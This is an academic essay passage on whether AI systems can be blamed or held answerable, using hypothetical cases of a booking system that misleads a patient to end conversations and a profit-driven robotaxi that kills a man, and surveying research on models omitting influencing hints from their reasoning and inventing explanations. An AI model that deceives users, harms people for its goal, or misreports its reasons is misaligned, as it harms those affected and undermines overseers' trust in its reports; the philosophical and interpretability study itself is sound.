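Hieronymi proposes that people are responsible for their attitudes because an attitude settles a question. In *Agency and Responsibility*, Hieronymi (2019) describes a person's will as the states of mind that embody their "take on the world", including what they think is true, important or worth doing. People cannot adopt such attitudes at will. For example, I cannot become offended because it might improve my bargaining position, since that does not show that anything offensive has happened. Still, other people can ask me to justify being offended, whereas they can only ask me to explain a headache.

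On this view, when the rational agent tells the patient that there is nothing earlier, it settles the question of what to tell her. Its answer treats keeping the conversation short as more important than the truth, and she can ask it to defend that answer whether or not it ever stepped back to reflect. Saying that it has always believed in honesty does not free it from having to defend the answer. Hieronymi points out that people sometimes do what they do not believe is worth doing, but in doing it intentionally they still take it to be worth doing. The agent believes one answer and acts on another, and the patient is complaining about the one it acted on.

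The fixed program never settles the question of whether to mislead anyone. Its programmers decided which list it would search, perhaps without thinking about patients. The reasons-responsive machine is a harder case, because when it notices that the patient needs to know and still sends the denial, it seems to have answered that question badly. If so, it may be answerable even though it cannot reflect, and Hieronymi's account would include some systems that Korsgaard's leaves out.

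Almost any behaviour can be described as answering a question, even a thermostat's, which can be described as settling whether the house needs heating. Hieronymi is writing about people, who clearly have beliefs and intentions, so anyone applying the account to machines needs a way to tell whether a machine has them too.

### Commitments and dispositions

*Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) takes up Akeel Bilgrami's distinction between a commitment and a disposition, which is only a tendency to behave in a certain way. According to Bilgrami, people committed to a standard must be ready to criticise themselves, or accept criticism from others, when they fall short of it, and to try to do better. So someone with a poor record can still be committed to a standard, like a person who admits to doing too little about climate change.

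Adding more dispositions does not produce a commitment. I may be disposed to become someone who scrolls through social media all day, but that does not mean I think I ought to become one.

This suggests that the system with the perfect score may lack a commitment to honesty. Its record shows that it is disposed to tell the truth, but a commitment would show mainly in how it dealt with a failure. Suppose an update stops it from checking the separate list of cancellations, and it wrongly tells a patient that there is nothing earlier. If, when she finds out and complains, it apologises because apologies calm people down, and then tells the next patient the same thing, it was never committed to honesty. If it accepts that it should not have told her something it had not checked, corrects the statement and is more careful with the next patient for that reason, it holds itself to a standard. Two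 systems could have identical records until the update and differ in this way afterwards.

### A behavioural test for commitment

Fleig-Goldstein wants a test for commitments that does not require anyone to read a machine's mind. Researchers have tried to identify what language models believe from their internal activity, but their methods can fail on something as simple as adding "not" to a sentence. Fleig-Goldstein begins with a table that separates commitment from compliance:

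| | Complies with the standard | Violates the standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Committed to it** | Praiseworthy moral agent | Accountable, and blameworthy unless there is an excuse |
| **Not committed to it** | Mere conformity, which earns no praise | Incompetent system, not accountable |

The system with the perfect score complies, so it belongs in the left-hand column, but its score does not show which row.

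The bottom right-hand cell implies that a clerk who has never cared about honesty is not accountable for lying, because he is not committed to honesty. This is odd, since most people would blame him more than a clerk who cares about honesty and slips. Fleig-Goldstein accepts something close to this, and holds that agents who persistently fail to adjust lack a capacity, although others may still confine them or take away their privileges. Hieronymi's view seems better here. People often reach adulthood too selfish or insensitive to do what morality demands, and the demands apply to them anyway. Fleig-Goldstein could instead require only a capacity for commitment, and sometimes puts the view that way. The clerk could then be to blame for not holding himself to a standard he could have adopted, but the fixed program could not be, because it was unable to adopt any standard.

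The test relies on resource-rationality, which means doing as well as possible at a goal, in a given environment, under the system's constraints. A constraint is any material fact about the system that makes the goal harder to achieve, such as a small memory, hunger or a misleading sentence in a language model's input. Meta-reflection is the capacity to remain resource-rational when the constraints change. Despite its name, it does not require a system to think about its own thoughts. The capacity is unbounded if it holds for changes to any of the constraints, and bounded if it holds for changes to only some of them. Fleig-Goldstein claims that a system is committed to a goal if and only if it has this capacity with respect to that goal, and that the bounds of the capacity show how strong the commitment is.

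Suppose the goal is to avoid misleading patients, and the hospital lets the system search only the main list. The best it can do is tell the patient it has checked only that list. If testers then give it access to the cancellations, it should search those too and tell her about Thursday. If they limit its replies to six words, it could still write "One Thursday, but reserved for emergencies". A system that kept saying it had checked only the main list, or shortened its reply to "Nothing earlier", would fail at that goal.

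Fleig-Goldstein uses vegans to explain the strength of a commitment. One will eat meat out of politeness or when there is nothing else on the menu, another only when starving on a desert island, and a third would rather die. One commitment is stronger than another if every constraint that defeats it also defeats the other, but not vice versa. This does not rank every pair. Someone who eats meat only to be polite is neither more nor less committed than someone who eats it only when a restaurant offers nothing else.

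The test can also distinguish two people who would both eat meat on the island, one who believes it is wrong and one who believes survival is a legitimate exception. A drug that gave them more willpower might stop the first, but it would not change what the second did. This captures part of Bilgrami's idea, since only the first is trying to do better.

On this basis, Fleig-Goldstein credits some language models with limited commitments. When a user insisted that 3 + 3 is 7, the early model GPT-3 might agree and apologise, while GPT-4 stood by 6. Some image generators did much worse. When asked for a room with no elephant, they drew a room with an elephant, and when users pointed this out, they apologised and drew another elephant. Newer ones handle this request better.

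### Whether the test is sufficient

Fleig-Goldstein imagines a toaster that fetches bread from the bread box, orders more online when the box is empty, and still makes toast when someone unplugs it. It passes the test for commitment, so it is committed to making toast. Even a stream that flows around obstacles might have a very weak commitment to flowing downhill. Fleig-Goldstein accepts these results because commitment comes in degrees, and a weak commitment does not make something a responsible agent.

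But the toaster does not seem to have even a weak form of what Bilgrami describes. It is not ready to accept criticism, and even if it were persistent enough to overcome any obstacle, it would still not hold that it ought to make toast.

The shopkeeper is also a problem for Fleig-Goldstein, who says that a system that recycles only to win people's trust, so that it can deceive them later, still has a limited commitment to recycling. By the same reasoning, the shopkeeper has a limited commitment to fair prices. A tester could find the limit by sending him a customer who will never discover that he has cheated, but only if the tester thinks of doing this. Fleig-Goldstein admits that predictions about untested conditions may be wrong, but maintains that a system that has passed under some conditions certainly has a commitment within them. That follows only if passing the test is enough for commitment,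 and the shopkeeper gives us reason to doubt that it is.

Another objection is that a committed agent must own up to its failures. Fleig-Goldstein notes that when users point out a serious mistake, language models often compliment them when they should apologise. Fleig-Goldstein doubts whether more meta-reflection alone would fix this, but replies that an agent needs meta-reflection to recognise an error as an error. The definition, however, covers only how well a system performs when its constraints change. A system might perform better after a complaint without regarding its earlier reply as something it should not have said.

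Testers could check for this by having some patients complain about false replies and others complain, just as angrily, about true ones. A system that only placated people would give in to both groups. One that accepted the justified complaints, politely rejected the others and changed its later replies accordingly would be doing much of what Bilgrami requires. This would be better evidence than persistence alone, but not proof, because the system might have learned which complaints to accept without caring about the standard.

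### Giving reasons as a public undertaking

In Robert Brandom's account of reason-giving, commitment is social. When people make a claim, they commit themselves to it, and others can ask what entitles them to it. Speakers track one another's commitments and entitlements, which Brandom calls scorekeeping. Someone whose claims turn out to conflict may lose the entitlement to one of them, and then has to repair it or take it back.

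If a clerk tells the patient there is no earlier appointment, he commits himself to there being none on either list. If she then learns about the Thursday cancellation, she can hold him to what he said. He has to show that she is mistaken, withdraw the claim or admit that he had no right to make it. "The hospital is holding it for emergencies" would explain why he did not offer it to her, but it would not entitle him to say there was none.

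*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) uses Brandom to argue that language models do not undertake commitments, however capable they become. Undertaking a commitment means holding a position in a practice where others can challenge you, sanction you and stop relying on your word, and where you bear the consequences. Fenoglio concludes that no behavioural evidence could show that a system holds such a position. If that is right, Fleig-Goldstein's test relies on the wrong kind of evidence.

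Fenoglio is right that behaviour alone does not create a social position, since someone can behave exactly like a judge without being one. But if the position depends on a practice, people could presumably extend the practice, and Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions might give AI systems a place in it. A hospital could let a booking agent make binding promises to patients and withdraw that power if the agent broke them. Doing this for the fixed program would be pointless, because it could not take account of having lost the power. So even on a social view, whether it makes sense to give a system the position depends partly on what the system can do.

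In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad (2026) applied Brandom's standard to Claude Sonnet's answer about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Muhammad treated the answer as a set of commitments, then pressed the model to use more morally loaded language and told it to assume a research finding that conflicted with one of its optimistic premises. The model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its view, but it did not clearly take responsibility for withdrawing what it had said. One answer from one model is little evidence about language models generally, but others could use the same method on a booking agent.

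Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models cannot have commitments. On this view, a commitment must mean something to the agent that makes it, and the agent must regard its actions as its own. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is malfunctioning, not mistaken, because its reading means something only to the people who use it. Keshet thinks the same is true of a language model, because it has learned only statistical patterns in text.

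The thermometer's readings get their meaning entirely from users, but the description of how a language model works does not show that the model is like the thermometer. List's point about levels of description suggests that a complete account of the clerk's neurons would leave out his commitments too. Keshet needs a further argument that nothing with this kind of mechanism could have states that mean something to it. Keshet also appeals to the symbol grounding problem, arguing that words learned only from other words have no connection to the things they are about. This argument is more serious, but it is weaker for a booking agent whose statements depend on real appointments and whose mistakes bring patients back to complain.

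### Asking too much of people

A machine might fail these tests only because they are too demanding. Most people rarely ask whether their reasons are good, and many could not say what a reason is. Safaei points out that most children and some adults lack the concept of a reason, yet can respond to reasons and deserve credit for it. Even people who have the concept often do what they should without thinking about it. Safaei also imagines a scientist who prevents someone from ever forming a belief about what they ought to do. It seems this person could still do the right thing for the right reason. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly likewise holds that good conduct does not require reflection.

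Korsgaard can reply that self-government is a capacity people need not always use. An honest clerk does not deliberate before telling each patient the truth, but if someone challenged him, he could ask himself whether he was right to do so. This reply accounts for people who act from habit, but not for young children, who may be unable to ask such a question. She could accept that young children are not yet fully self-governing, which fits the common view that they are less responsible than adults.

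*Agency and Normative Self-Governance* considers another reply, that people can respond to something as a reason without representing it as one. A child might comfort a crying friend because the friend is sad, without thinking that the sadness is a reason to do so. The paper treats this reply as promising, but argues that it works only if reasons can be explained in terms of something more basic. Philosophers who think that reasons can't be explained this way may therefore reject the reply.

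The objection has less force against Hieronymi, since a child who hides a toy from her brother has settled whether to share it, whatever she thinks about reasons. Bilgrami's condition is not very demanding either. A six-year-old who cannot define honesty can understand "You said you hadn't eaten it, and you had", feel that this is a fair complaint, and try not to lie next time. A machine should not need a theory of reasons if a child does not, but we can reasonably ask whether it, like the child, can recognise a fair complaint and change what it does because the complaint is fair.

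## Whether criticism needs a will or feelings as its object

A child lies because she wants something, and she usually feels bad once she accepts that she should not have lied. Nobody has shown that a booking system feels anything, and philosophers disagree about whether it could want anything. If moral criticism is a response to ill will or indifference, there may be nothing in a machine for it to respond to.

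Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, argue that some present and near-future AI systems can show a lack of good will and be blameworthy for it. They mean this only in the attributability sense. By blame they mean a negative moral judgement together with disapproval. It need not involve anger, and it does not imply that the target deserves punishment or owes anyone a justification.

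### Two taxi drivers

Travis drives a taxi and cares only about profit. He has learned that breaking traffic rules pays when nobody is watching. One night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane. Travis cannot drive around him, and stopping or turning back would take time. His passengers are deep in conversation and nobody else is around, so he runs the man over.

Tesber is a self-driving taxi whose main goal, like Travis's, is to maximise profit, and it has learned the same thing about traffic rules. It detects the man, registers that nobody is watching, infers that running him over is the most efficient option, and does so. If indifference to the man's life makes Travis blameworthy, it seems Tesber must be too, unless "indifference" is only a metaphor when people apply it to a machine.

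To show that it is not a metaphor, Altehenger and colleagues use a theory by Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder. On this theory, to care about something is to desire it intrinsically, which means for its own sake and not as a means to something else. Their argument can be put like this:

1. An agent is blameworthy for conduct that its lack of good will explains.
2. Good will consists of intrinsic desires for what is right or good, or for some part of it, such as telling the truth or not killing people.
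3. Some AI systems have intrinsic desires but lack these ones, and this explains some of the harm they do.
4. So some AI systems are blameworthy for some of the harm they do.

A booking system that wanted only to keep conversations short, and had no desire to tell patients the truth, would be blameworthy for misleading them in the same way.

One worry about the first premise is that many things lack good will. Toddlers and dogs, for example, have desires but presumably no intrinsic desire to avoid killing people, yet few would call them ruthless. Altehenger and colleagues reply that a missing desire does not always explain what happens. Crops may fail because the rains did not arrive, but not because aliens neglected to bring eternal life to every creature on Earth, although that would also have saved them. According to Arpaly and Schroeder, this is because the rains could easily have come,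 whereas the aliens could not. Similarly, Tesber's designers could easily have given it a desire not to kill, but biology prevents a toddler or a dog from having such a sophisticated desire.

This seems to draw the line in the wrong place, because how easily somebody else could have changed Tesber has little to do with what Tesber is like. If the manufacturer had used hardware that could never support the extra desire, Tesber would treat the man the same way, yet on this account it would no longer be blameworthy. Altehenger and colleagues add that blaming toddlers and dogs would not be so bad, because attributability does not license punishing them. That is true, but it also suggests that this kind of blameworthiness is weaker than what most people mean by the word.

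### Huckleberry Finn

Arpaly argues that a person's will can be good or bad without moral reflection, so Tesber might not be excused just because it never asked itself whether profit justifies killing. Arpaly's example is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who is helping Jim escape from slavery but has grown up believing that this is stealing from Jim's owner. Huck sets out to turn Jim in, but when he meets two armed men looking for runaways, he finds he can't do it and lies to protect Jim. Afterwards he feels bad because he thinks he has done wrong.

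Huck concluded that he should do the wrong thing, but he still seems to deserve credit for doing the right one. On Arpaly's reading, he acts as he does because his time with Jim has led him to see Jim as a person like himself. He therefore wants something that is in fact right, though he would never call it right.

Korsgaard's defenders could answer that Huck was lucky to have a kind impulse when the men appeared. That would be a good answer if his kindness were a passing mood, but it is less convincing if his view of Jim has changed permanently. And if Huck can deserve credit for good will he does not endorse, someone can presumably deserve blame for indifference they have never examined. So Tesber's inability to reflect would not by itself excuse it. But Huck is very fond of Jim, so his case does not show that a will can exist without feelings.

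### Indifference and the capacity to care

A landslide that buries a man has neither good will nor indifference towards him, because nothing can matter to it. The same may be true of Tesber. David Shoemaker thinks that caring is a disposition to have certain emotions, so someone who cares about a friend will tend to be upset when things go badly for her. *Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021) quotes a passage in which he argues that a being without feelings could not care about anything, and that none of its options would matter more to it than any other.

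This is the most serious objection to treating good will as a matter of desire. In one sense, Tesber's options are clearly not equal to it, because it ranks them by profit and counts the man as a delay, which a landslide does not do. But a defender of Shoemaker can say that ranking options is not the same as caring which one happens, and that only something able to care can be indifferent in a way that reflects badly on it.

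Altehenger and colleagues do not refute this view. They set aside theories that base good will on emotions, because they don't want to claim that AI systems have emotions, and for a similar reason they set aside theories like Scanlon's and Smith's, which base good will on judgements about reasons. Their conclusion therefore depends on Arpaly and Schroeder's theory. Altehenger and colleagues accept that someone who finds the conclusion absurd could treat it as evidence against that theory, or against the leading theories of desire.

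### Whether machines want anything

There are four main theories of what it is to desire something intrinsically, and Altehenger and colleagues think Tesber does well on most of them:

- **Functionalist:** a desire for profit is a disposition to do whatever one represents as likely to bring profit. The desire is intrinsic if it does not depend on a more basic one. Tesber has such a disposition.
- **Teleofunctionalist:** a desire is a state whose function is to cause behaviour of this kind. Evolution or learning usually gives people's states their functions, but a designer can do so too.
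- **Reward theory:** a desire belongs to a system that learns from rewards. Suppose Louis steps back correctly while dancing with Ella, and she smiles. If the smile triggers a signal that makes him more likely to repeat the step, he intrinsically desires that people smile at him. Tesber desires profit if profit has the same effect on it.
- **Phenomenological:** a desire is a disposition to have feelings, such as pleasure when one gets what one wants. Altehenger and colleagues regard it as an open question whether AI systems could have feelings.

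The reward theory, which is Arpaly and Schroeder's own, fits Tesber better than it fits a language model that answers patients. Once such a model is in use, it normally receives no signal that makes it more likely to repeat whatever has just worked. On the reward theory, it may therefore want nothing while in use at the hospital, even if its developer trained it with rewards. On the functionalist theory, it could still want to keep conversations short. This may be a reason to doubt the reward theory more than a reason to doubt that the model has desires, since a man whose brain injury stopped him from learning through rewards would presumably still want to eat.

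In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler argues that present systems have no mental states, and therefore no desires. One test Semler uses is whether attributing beliefs and desires to a system is a useful way to explain and predict what it does. The attribution must be more than possible, since people can also say that a volcano wants to spew lava, but it need not be indispensable, since someone could in principle explain human behaviour by describing neurons.

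Semler thinks language models fail this test because their apparent beliefs and desires are too unstable. Rewording a question can change the answer, and users can talk a model out of its safety rules. A person playing twenty questions chooses an object at the start, but a language model may not have done so. If a user asks it to regenerate its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. Semler concludes that it is more useful to describe the model as predicting text. The chess program AlphaZero also fails the test, because it stopped learning when its training ended. If the rules of chess changed, it would keep making moves that were now illegal, however often it lost.

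Another test is whether a system has internal representations of things in the world. Semler doubts that language models do, since they may represent only how people use words. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models do have robust representations, and that neither their lack of senses nor their tendency to memorise text shows otherwise. But they find the evidence inconclusive on whether the models also have stable dispositions to act. At least on the functionalist theory, blaming a model for a lack of good will requires such dispositions, so even this more favourable assessment does not establish that the model has desires.

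Semler's evidence comes mostly from models of the GPT-4 generation, and some of it, such as their poor arithmetic, no longer applies to the strongest models. Current AI agents can also pursue a goal through many steps and try something else when one step fails, which makes it more useful to explain their behaviour by what they are trying to do. Instability still matters, but testers can measure it. If a booking system cuts the conversation short in response to nearly all of a hundred differently worded requests, "it is trying to end the conversation" is a useful explanation, even if a clever user could talk it out of doing so, as people can often talk one another out of things.

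### Moral zombies

Véliz would not regard a stable goal as enough. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves the same way but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity or betray its friends as people do, but without feeling compassion or guilt. Véliz argues that it would not be a moral agent, and that algorithms are similar because they lack sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain.

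Véliz argues that nobody can understand what it means to hurt someone without knowing what pain is like, and that a being that feels nothing can't value anything. Its "values" could only be items on a list with numbers for their importance, and a being that values nothing cannot act for moral reasons. Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to get off her foot because it is hurting her, and it moves. Véliz doubts that it is responding to her reason if it has never felt pain. It would need some experience of pleasure and pain, though not of the same pain, since people who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour.

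Véliz gives other reasons that are less convincing. She argues that algorithms could not have acted otherwise, given their design and input, but if that were an excuse, it would probably excuse the clerk too. She also argues that people can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with reasons. That was true of most software in 2021, but a patient can now change a language model's reply by explaining why she needs to know about the Thursday appointment. This may not be persuasion in the full sense, but it is not programming either.

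Semler (2025) replies to the main argument in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. Phenomenal consciousness means having experiences that feel like something, whether or not they are pleasant or painful. Semler argues that a being could act intentionally, possess moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality without it. For example, believing that Switzerland is a country does not feel like anything, and neither does wanting a marker to write on a whiteboard.

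Pain is harder for Semler, because knowing what it feels like is part of having the concept. But people also think about pain from the outside when someone else is in pain. A being that had never felt pain could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that it affects how they act, and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this would be enough for the being to know its obligations. For moral understanding, Semler adopts a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills, none of which seems to require feelings. They include following an explanation of why something is wrong, giving it in one's own words and applying it to a similar case.

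Semler also questions how much a little experience helps. Someone cannot claim to understand depression just because they have been sad. People know it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although they cannot imagine being one. Véliz could reply that everyone in these examples has felt something, and could not otherwise extend their understanding to others. Semler admits that no existing being could settle this, and that the argument may only shift the burden of proof to those who think consciousness is necessary.

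The answer may depend on the wrong being criticised. To understand why it is wrong to mislead the patient about her appointment, a system has to understand that she will rely on its reply when deciding, say, whether to borrow money for a private operation. That does not seem to require knowing what anything feels like. The ability to feel seems more relevant to understanding how bad eleven weeks of pain would be, although a system could learn a good deal about this from what patients would give up to avoid it. So even if Véliz is right about pain, a system's lack of feeling might not excuse its dishonesty.

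### Suffering and punishment

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that would normally be a war crime. He rules out the weapon itself, arguing that only something that can be punished can be responsible, and only something that can suffer can be punished. Véliz agrees that punishing a robot would be "mere staging". Locking it in a cell would not punish it, because losing freedom is a punishment only for someone who values it.

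Sparrow's argument is weakest where it moves from responsibility to punishment. A woman can hold her dying brother answerable by telling him that he treated her cruelly and asking him why, even when it is too late for anyone to punish him. Sparrow could reply that the brother is still the kind of being that people can punish, but it is not clear why that should matter to her question. Even punishment may not require feelings. Semler suggests in the thesis that frustrating a being's desires could be enough, though this will not satisfy anyone who thinks a wrongdoer should feel the punishment.

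### Psychopaths

Psychopaths are a hard case because they have desires and can feel pleasure and pain, but seem to lack guilt, remorse and sympathy. They can discuss moral arguments and report what other people think is wrong. If they are not responsible for what they do, then intelligence and some capacity for feeling are not enough for responsibility, and a machine without feelings would seem even less likely to be responsible.

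Neil Levy argues that psychopaths are not full moral agents, because they do not respond to moral reasons as moral reasons and are not responsible for this. Gary Watson thinks that psychopaths' cruelty is real cruelty, so people can attribute it to them. But he thinks they cannot recognise that other people have claims on them, so they cannot take part in the exchange of demands and replies that accountability involves.

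Matthew Talbert thinks psychopaths can be blameworthy even if they cannot see what is wrong with their conduct. A psychopath who knows that he will hurt someone, and goes ahead, treats her suffering as no reason to stop. This expresses contempt for her, and she can reasonably resent it whether or not he could have learned to think differently.

Talbert is surely right that contempt is still contempt even when the person who feels it cannot get rid of it. But a demand for recognition seems out of place if its target cannot recognise anyone, so Watson's division looks more plausible than either extreme. It is also unclear what psychopaths lack. Semler points out that they may understand morality but not be motivated by it, which would make them bad moral agents rather than exempt ones. Alternatively, they may have a more general difficulty governing themselves rationally.

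Altehenger and colleagues cite Watson, Talbert and Shoemaker to show that Travis could be blameworthy even if he were a psychopath. This gives less support to blaming Tesber. A psychopath knows what pain is like and tries to avoid his own, so when he ignores someone else's pain, he discounts something he knows is bad. Tesber may count the man only as a delay. Talbert also holds that contempt involves judging which considerations are reasons, and Altehenger and colleagues do not claim that AI systems can do this.

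### What each missing capacity would remove

A system could lack any of these capacities, and each would affect the three senses of responsibility differently:

| What the system lacks | Attributability | Answerability | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything that plays the role of a desire or a judgement | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Judgements about reasons, but not desires | Remains, if good will is a matter of desire | Removed | Removed |
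| The ability to see other people's interests as reasons | Remains | Disputed | Removed for Watson, but not for Talbert |
| Feelings | Remains, unless caring requires emotion | Remains, if moral understanding does not require feelings | Partly removed |

A system with no desires or judgements has no will that its conduct could reveal. If it has desires but makes no judgements about reasons, people might still call it ruthless, but they could not properly ask it to justify what it did, because it never judged that anything justified its action. It could not understand a moral demand either. A system that resembles a psychopath has reasons to give but may be unable to see why they are bad ones, so whether it is answerable is disputed.

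A system without feelings could not suffer from punishment or feel guilty when someone resented what it did. If resentment is a demand for guilt, resenting such a system would be out of place. But a claim for redress concerns what the victim has lost, not what the wrongdoer feels. If the booking system were a rational agent without feelings, the patient could still call its reply dishonest, ask it to justify the reply, and insist that it correct her record and offer her the next free appointment.

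## Whether the system can give its own reasons

A patient who wants the booking system to justify its reply might type, "Why did you tell me there was nothing earlier?" The system could give a causal explanation, for example that it searched only the main list or that its training rewarded short conversations. It could give a justification composed afterwards, such as that urgent cases need the cancelled appointments more than she does. That might be a decent defence of not offering her Thursday, even if it played no part in what the system did. Or it could give the reason it acted on, which was that saying there was nothing earlier would end the conversation sooner.

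Answering for an act means justifying it by the reasons one acted on, even bad ones like the clerk's wish for his lunch. If he invents a policy about emergencies instead, the woman he misled will argue about the policy, and nothing she says will address his actual reason for misleading her.

The fixed program can offer only a causal explanation, because it did not act on a reason. Many people think this is true of every machine. A system that did have reasons could still be unable to report them. A man who attacks a colleague's work out of envy may sincerely believe that he is defending standards. The colleague can hold him answerable for the attack, although he would give her the wrong reason for it.

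### Who owes the patient an answer

Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, assumes that only humans can really give reasons, because AI lacks the freedom and consciousness that moral agency requires. The paper's main argument is that the people who build and use AI owe reasons to those it affects. For example, a judge who lengthens a prison sentence because software recommends it, but cannot explain the recommendation, does not fully know what she is doing. She also fails the prisoner, who can rightly ask her why. Coeckelbergh concludes that a system's own explanations matter because they help people give these reasons.

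This seems right about what people owe, whether or not machines have reasons to give. The hospital would owe the patient an answer even if its system could also give her one, just as it would if a clerk had lied to her.

Tigard (2021), in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, thinks people lose something valuable if a human stand-in always has to answer for a device. Michael McKenna describes holding someone responsible as a kind of conversation: a person acts, somebody objects, and the person replies with an excuse, a justification or an admission. Tigard wants some devices to take part in such exchanges, which would require "technological answerability", the capacity to recognise human demands for answers and respond accordingly. For example, if a robotic assistant dims an elderly woman's lights and she asks why, it could tell her that she sleeps better when the evening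 lighting starts at seven. A music app could admit that a record label had paid for its recommendation.

Tigard accepts that machines do not have reasons in the sense humans do, and does not claim that they are moral agents. The case for technological answerability is that it would help people understand what the devices around them are doing. People often don't want a full explanation. If you ask a friend why he chews with his mouth open, "Because I need to breathe while eating" is accurate but unhelpful, and "Sorry, I have a cold" is much better.

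But "I have a cold" is a good answer only if the speaker has one. Tigard's definition does not require a device's answers to be true, although Tigard recognises the danger of deception. A booking system could recognise the patient's question, respond politely and satisfy her with a reason it had just made up. The value of its answers therefore depends on whether they accurately describe what caused its behaviour.

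### Hints that models leave out

When a language model explains an answer it has already given, it performs a further computation on the text so far, including that answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees that this computation uses whatever led to the answer. The model might construct a plausible story from the answer alone. Even models that write out their reasoning before they answer can leave out something that influenced them.

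Researchers add hints to exam questions to test whether a model's written reasoning includes what influenced its answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with hints and examined the cases in which a hint had changed the answer. Claude's written reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 downloadable models, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The hints included a professor's opinion, an earlier answer and a leaked answer key. The models acknowledged the hints that had swayed them in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, and training method predicted this rate better than model size did. Leaving out an influence is therefore still common in such models, but not inevitable.

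The patient would normally see only the system's answer, not its reasoning. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the two in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint. Words connected with the hint appeared in the reasoning but not the answer in 55.4% of cases, in both in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest score in the earlier paper, but it mentioned the hint only in its reasoning in 92.5% of cases. A system can therefore be fairly open in its reasoning but leave the same information out of the answer the patient reads.

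These figures need some care because Young searched for keywords such as "professor" and "leaked", so a model that mentioned a hint only to dismiss it would count as acknowledging it. The models were also answering exam questions, and nobody had asked them what influenced their answers. Young suggests that they leave out the hints because of how developers train them, not because they intend to deceive anyone.

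*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a model's reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose a professor tells a student that the answer is B, and the student then finds a good argument for B. If the argument convinced her, she can leave the professor out without misrepresenting her reasons. But if she would have found an equally good argument for C had the professor said C, her argument looks much more like a justification composed afterwards. One omission does not show which happened, so testers need to vary the hint and see whether the argument changes to match.

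### Moral explanations

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, examined how 13 models justified their choices in six moral dilemmas. Other models graded more than 600 responses using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the models' responses, compared with about 20% of people's. Kasat and colleagues argue that the models have learned to talk like morally mature people without having developed as people do, which they call "moral ventriloquism".

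The high scores are weak evidence of this because, as Kasat and colleagues acknowledge, developers train models to produce the kind of language that Kohlberg's top stages describe. But people also learn moral language from others, and many come to mean it. Each model also tended to score at a similar stage in every dilemma. Kasat and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was not reasoning about the details, but someone with settled principles might score the same way.

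Their finding about choices is more relevant to answerability. Some models gave high-stage justifications for choices that seemed to fit a lower stage, and a justification that does not fit a choice is unlikely to be the reason for it. Still, the models' justifications and choices generally matched. Choices are also hard to assign to a stage, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons. In his best-known dilemma, a man can steal a drug to save his dying wife because he values life above property, or because he would be lonely without her.

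### Checking reports against internal states

Researchers can test a model's reports about itself more directly if they know what is going on inside it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) found the pattern of internal activity for a word by recording a Claude model's activity when a user asked about that word and subtracting its average activity for other words. Lindsey then added this known pattern to the model's activity in an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

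At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the word about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", it denied noticing anything but added that the ocean remained calm.

Another experiment in Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) bears more closely on responsibility. Researchers asked the model what word came to mind when it read a sentence about a crooked painting, but they wrote its reply, "bread", for it. When they asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually apologised and called it an accident. They then repeated the test, this time adding the pattern for "bread" to the model's activity before the reply. The model now accepted the word as its own and said it had been thinking of a short story in which "bread" came after a line about a painting.

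Adding the pattern after the reply did not have this effect. The model therefore seems to check whether the word matches what it was about to say, not just whether it fits the sentence. That would help an agent disown a message that a hospital's filter had put in place of its own. But the model also invented a reason for a word that researchers had planted, so a model that can recognise its intention may still be unable to explain it.

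More recent work suggests that models can do better than they do by default. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that a little extra training enabled models to detect up to 95.5% of injections and name 71.2% of the concepts, including ones not in the training. It also reports that models often detect something unusual but misname it. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, studied a model that almost always denied any injection. When they gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with very few extra false alarms. So a model's denial that anything influenced it is not good evidence either.

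A system that can notice a planted word is still far from knowing why it misled a patient. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Introspective Coupling* by training models to report whether a feature of a request had changed their answer. One task used Reddit posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. A model may judge the same conduct more kindly if the story is in the first person, and the researchers trained it to predict when this would happen.

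The training examples described how the model behaved before training. Its behaviour then changed slightly, so some of the examples became wrong. Where the examples and the new behaviour disagreed, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour 82% of the time. The figure was 79% for hints in exam questions and 63% for decisions to refuse a request. In the exam task, changes to the model's internal activity that affected its answers also tended to affect its explanations in the same way. This suggests that the model was not just repeating what it had learned to say about itself. The effect disappeared when the training did nothing to keep the model's behaviour close to what it had been.

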